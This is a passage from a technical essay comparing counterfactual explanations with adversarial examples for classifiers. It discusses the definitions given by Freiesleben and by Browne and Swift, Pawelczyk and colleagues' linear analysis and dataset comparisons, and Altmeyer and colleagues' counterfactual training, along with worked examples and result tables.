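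Nobody can look up that correct decision. Browne and Swift observe that a digit is a 6 or not whatever the model outputs, but that a lender's model itself determines the loan decision, with no independent truth to check it against. One could use repayment as the truth, but the better-paid applicant is hypothetical, so there is no repayment to observe. Freiesleben acknowledges that correct labels are often expensive or unknown, and suggests using causal knowledge instead. An adversarial example would then be a small change to causally irrelevant features that alters the decision. Such knowledge is very hard to obtain for pixels.

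The panda with invisible noise is easier to judge because people still see a panda. The label "gibbon" is therefore wrong, and the image is an adversarial example. If no smaller change alters the label, the image is also a counterfactual by Freiesleben's definition. But Freiesleben reserves the term "counterfactual explanation" for a counterfactual presented in a way that a person can understand. The noise doesn't meet that condition, for much the same reason that Browne and Swift would give.

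The two accounts come apart on other cases. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who obtains a loan by listing two more pets than she has.

| Change | Do the changed features mean something? | Is the new label wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | Yes | Only if such applicants should be refused |
| Two more pets on the form | Yes | Yes, if pets have no bearing on repayment |
| Invisible noise on a panda | No | Yes |
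| A 3 redrawn as a 9 | The shape does, single pixels do not | No |

The pets count as an attack, but also as an informative explanation, because they show that the model relies on something it should ignore. Browne and Swift likewise say that a counterfactual that changes race or age is still explanatory, even if it only justifies disregarding the decision. The two tests are therefore separate, and one change can pass or fail both.

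Neither test identifies every fraud. An applicant who earns £30,000 but types £45,000 gives the model the same input as an honest applicant who earns £45,000. If approving that input is correct, the lie is not an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, which assigns the correct label to the input rather than to the applicant.

### When the two solutions coincide

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, studied how far apart the results of the two kinds of method are. Their theory covers models that are linear near the input, with a score $w^\top x + b$ that is positive for approval. Suppose a refused applicant's score is $m$ below zero and both methods use the squared L2 distance.

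Carlini and Wagner's method uses a hinge. Pawelczyk and colleagues give the two classes scores of opposite sign, so the logit margin is twice the remaining gap, and the method minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(0,\; 2(m - w^\top \delta)\big)$$

While the attack fails, the derivative is zero at $\delta = c\,w$. This point reaches the boundary when $c = m/\|w\|_2^2$, and the solution stays on the boundary for any larger $c$.

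Wachter and colleagues' method has a squared loss. With a target score of 0 and a weight $a$ on the loss, it minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + a\,(w^\top \delta - m)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\delta = \frac{a\,m}{1 + a\|w\|_2^2}\; w$$

Both changes point in the direction $w$ and differ only in length. The second does not reach the boundary at any finite $a$, so the two solutions coincide on the boundary only in the limit of large $a$. They also coincide at finite weights if $c$ equals the fraction in the last formula, but then neither changes the decision.

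Pawelczyk and colleagues claim that both reach the boundary at a finite weight, which in this notation is $a = 1 - 1/\|w\|_2^2$. This claim comes from an error in their appendix, where the solution has an extra factor of the weight on the distance. At that value of $a$, $1/\|w\|_2^2$ of the gap remains, which is a quarter when $\|w\|_2 = 2$. Their formula also gives a negative weight when $\|w\|_2$ is below 1, as they note.

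The slip does not affect their upper bound on the distance between the two results:

$$\|x_{\text{Wachter}} - x_{\text{CW}}\|_p \;\le\; \left\| a\,m\left(I - \frac{a\,w w^\top}{1 + a\|w\|_2^2}\right) - c\,I \right\|_p \|w\|_p$$

The first factor on the right is the norm of a matrix, which measures its largest effect in any direction. This includes directions perpendicular to $w$, in which neither method moves. The bound can therefore be very loose. Take $w = (1.2, 1.6)$, $m = 2$ and $c = 0.5$, so that Carlini and Wagner's solution is $(0.6, 0.8)$, at an L2 distance of 1:

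| Weight $a$ | L2 distance of Wachter's solution | Actual gap between the two | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 39 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 399 |

The bound grows as the two solutions converge. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no violations of it on real data, but that is weak evidence that the results are similar.

Their direct comparisons are more informative. They used census data on 48,842 people, records of 10,000 defendants from COMPAS (a dataset about bail decisions) and 1,000 German credit applications. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, then searched for changes that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. They let every feature vary so that the comparison between methods would be fair.

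The comparison also includes a second pair of methods, C-CHVAE for explanations and natural adversarial examples (NAE) for attacks. Both use a generator, a network that turns a short code into a realistic input. Both methods try codes at growing distances from the original's code until the model assigns a generated input to a different class from the original. If no features are fixed and the generator is the same, the two methods solve the same problem.

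The next table gives the average rank correlation between the feature changes that the methods made with the neural networks. A value of 1 means that two methods rank these changes in the same order.

| Explanation method and dataset | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter, census | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Wachter, COMPAS | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE, census | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
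| C-CHVAE, COMPAS | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Each explanation method agrees much more closely with attacks that search the same space than with other attacks. The values near 1 for C-CHVAE and NAE are unsurprising, since Pawelczyk and colleagues gave both the same autoencoder. For logistic regression, the linear theory predicts a correlation of exactly 1 between Wachter's method and each of the two gradient-based attacks. On the census data the correlations were 0.95 and 0.92, perhaps because the optimiser had not fully converged.

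The agreement also depends on using the L2 distance. With the weighted L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, their method would tend to change fewer features than these attacks do.

Some researchers now use the overlap on purpose. *ATEX-CF* (2026) describes a method for explaining the labels that neural networks give to the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. Earlier methods mostly explained a label by deleting connections. This one also adds connections and uses attack strategies to find the additions with the most effect.

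### Constraining the search or changing the model

A search over pixels usually returns noise. Freiesleben's explanation is that real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and those of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another label therefore probably resembles nothing in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs. A better distance measure may not help, because the two panda images look almost identical and any sensible measure would put them close together.

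That leaves two options, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants whose score is positive. Feature $u$ is typically 1 for good borrowers and −1 for bad ones. Feature $v$ hardly varies and lies between −0.01 and 0.01 for everyone. The scores $u + 10v$ and $u + 0.1v$ give the same decisions on typical applicants, because $v$ never adds more than 0.1. For a refused applicant with $u = -1$ and $v = 0$, the closest changes are:

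| Model and search | Change in $u$ | Change in $v$ | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u + 10v$, unrestricted | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $u + 10v$, with $v$ held at 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $u + 0.1v$, unrestricted | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The first result is a small-scale adversarial example, with a value of $v$ ten times larger than any in the data. Either restricting the search or training a model that is less sensitive to $v$ removes it.

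The autoencoder and prototype penalties discourage unrealistic images but don't exclude them. A stricter method searches over a generator's codes instead of pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, do this for handwritten digits and photographs of faces. They also use a set of image descriptors to measure what changed between the original and the counterfactual, which partly meets Browne and Swift's demand for meaningful features. Jeanneret (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, passes the attack through a diffusion model, which removes noise from images, to filter out the fine patterns typical of attacks. This works on both robust and non-robust classifiers.

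However, plausibility alone does not make an attack an explanation. NAE is an attack whose inputs are meant to look natural, and it solves the same problem as C-CHVAE, a counterfactual explanation method.

The other option is to change the model. Augustin, Meinke and Hein found in 2020 that counterfactuals tend to be more meaningful when the model is more robust to adversarial examples, according to Altmeyer and colleagues. Schut and colleagues found in 2021 that interpretable counterfactuals are almost trivial to generate for ensembles of adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training makes small, meaningless changes less effective, so a search has to make larger changes to features that matter, as in the last row of the table.

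### Training on counterfactuals

In counterfactual training, a method by Altmeyer and colleagues, each search run during training can yield both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. The end point counts as a counterfactual if it reaches the required probability for a randomly chosen target class. An earlier point on the same path counts as an adversarial example if no feature has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. Altmeyer and colleagues note that this second criterion departs from Freiesleben's definition because it depends on the size of the change rather than on misclassification.

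The network then trains on a sum of terms. With $Z_t$ for the logit of the target class, $x^+$ for a real example of that class, $x'$ for the counterfactual and $x'_\varepsilon$ for the adversarial example, the main ones are

$$\text{loss}(x, y) + \lambda_1\big(Z_t(x') - Z_t(x^+)\big) + \lambda_2\,\text{loss}(x'_\varepsilon, y)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second lowers the target class's logit at the counterfactual and raises it at the real example. If these logits are 6 and 4, their difference is 2, and training reduces this difference until counterfactuals no longer score higher than real members of the class. The third term is adversarial training, which teaches the network to keep the original label after a small change. A further penalty keeps the logits in the second term from growing too large.

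Altmeyer and colleagues compared this with conventional training on nine datasets. They measured implausibility as the average L1 distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the target class, and as the mismatch between the distributions of counterfactuals and real examples. They also measured the distance to a counterfactual when certain features, such as age, could not change. The table gives the percentage reduction in each measure on six of the datasets, so a negative number is an increase. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 1% level.

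| Dataset | Distance to real examples | Distribution mismatch | Distance with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles | 59* | 94* | 43* |
| Census income | 0 | 34* | 4 |
| California housing | 11* | 63* | 44* |
| Credit-card default | 10* | 50* | −18* |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11* | 25* | 66* |
| MNIST | 6* | −70 | −35* |

The reduction of "up to 90%" in the paper's introduction comes from the circles, an artificial dataset with two features. On real data, the counterfactuals moved at most 11% closer to real examples. The averages also cover only successful searches. On the credit-card data, the success rate fell from 100% to 72%, so some of the gain may come from excluding difficult cases.

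Altmeyer and colleagues attribute the longer changes on MNIST to counterfactual training, which removed the small adversarial changes that worked on the conventional network. Networks trained this way were also much more robust to the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, with changes of up to 0.1 per feature. Accuracy on unaltered data hardly fell, except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

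To separate the effects, they also trained networks with only one of the two added terms. Adversarial training alone improved plausibility more often than it reduced it, and it helped substantially on the real tabular datasets. These results support the earlier findings about robust models but also suggest that robustness does not guarantee plausible counterfactuals. In the best settings, the term that compares counterfactuals with real examples had the larger effect.

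### Plausible or faithful?

A plausible counterfactual may hide what the model responds to. In the example with $u + 10v$, the applicant learns from the restricted search that raising $u$ by 1 would work, but not that a change of 0.1 in $v$ would also work. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that one can generate plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to adversarial ones. They call a counterfactual plausible if it is consistent with the real data, and faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the target class.

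The distinction mattered in their experiments. When they generated the training counterfactuals with REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's codes, plausibility often improved less and sometimes got worse. They argue that such counterfactuals depend heavily on the autoencoder, so the network learns little from them about its own faults. The best results came from ECCCo, which aims for faithfulness.

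A person cannot act on an implausible counterfactual. No applicant has a $v$ of 0.1, so advice to acquire one is useless. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and change a future one. The restricted search serves the last aim better, though even plausible advice can fail. Freiesleben points out that an applicant may need years to raise her salary, and by then she is older and the bank may use a different model.

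The unrestricted result is more useful for contesting a decision or finding faults in a model, because it shows the model's sensitivity to $v$. A lender can therefore reasonably give applicants the restricted result and its own auditors the unrestricted one. Retraining the model brings the two results closer, but only the model's owner can do that. A counterfactual for the new model also does not explain a loan refusal based on the old one.
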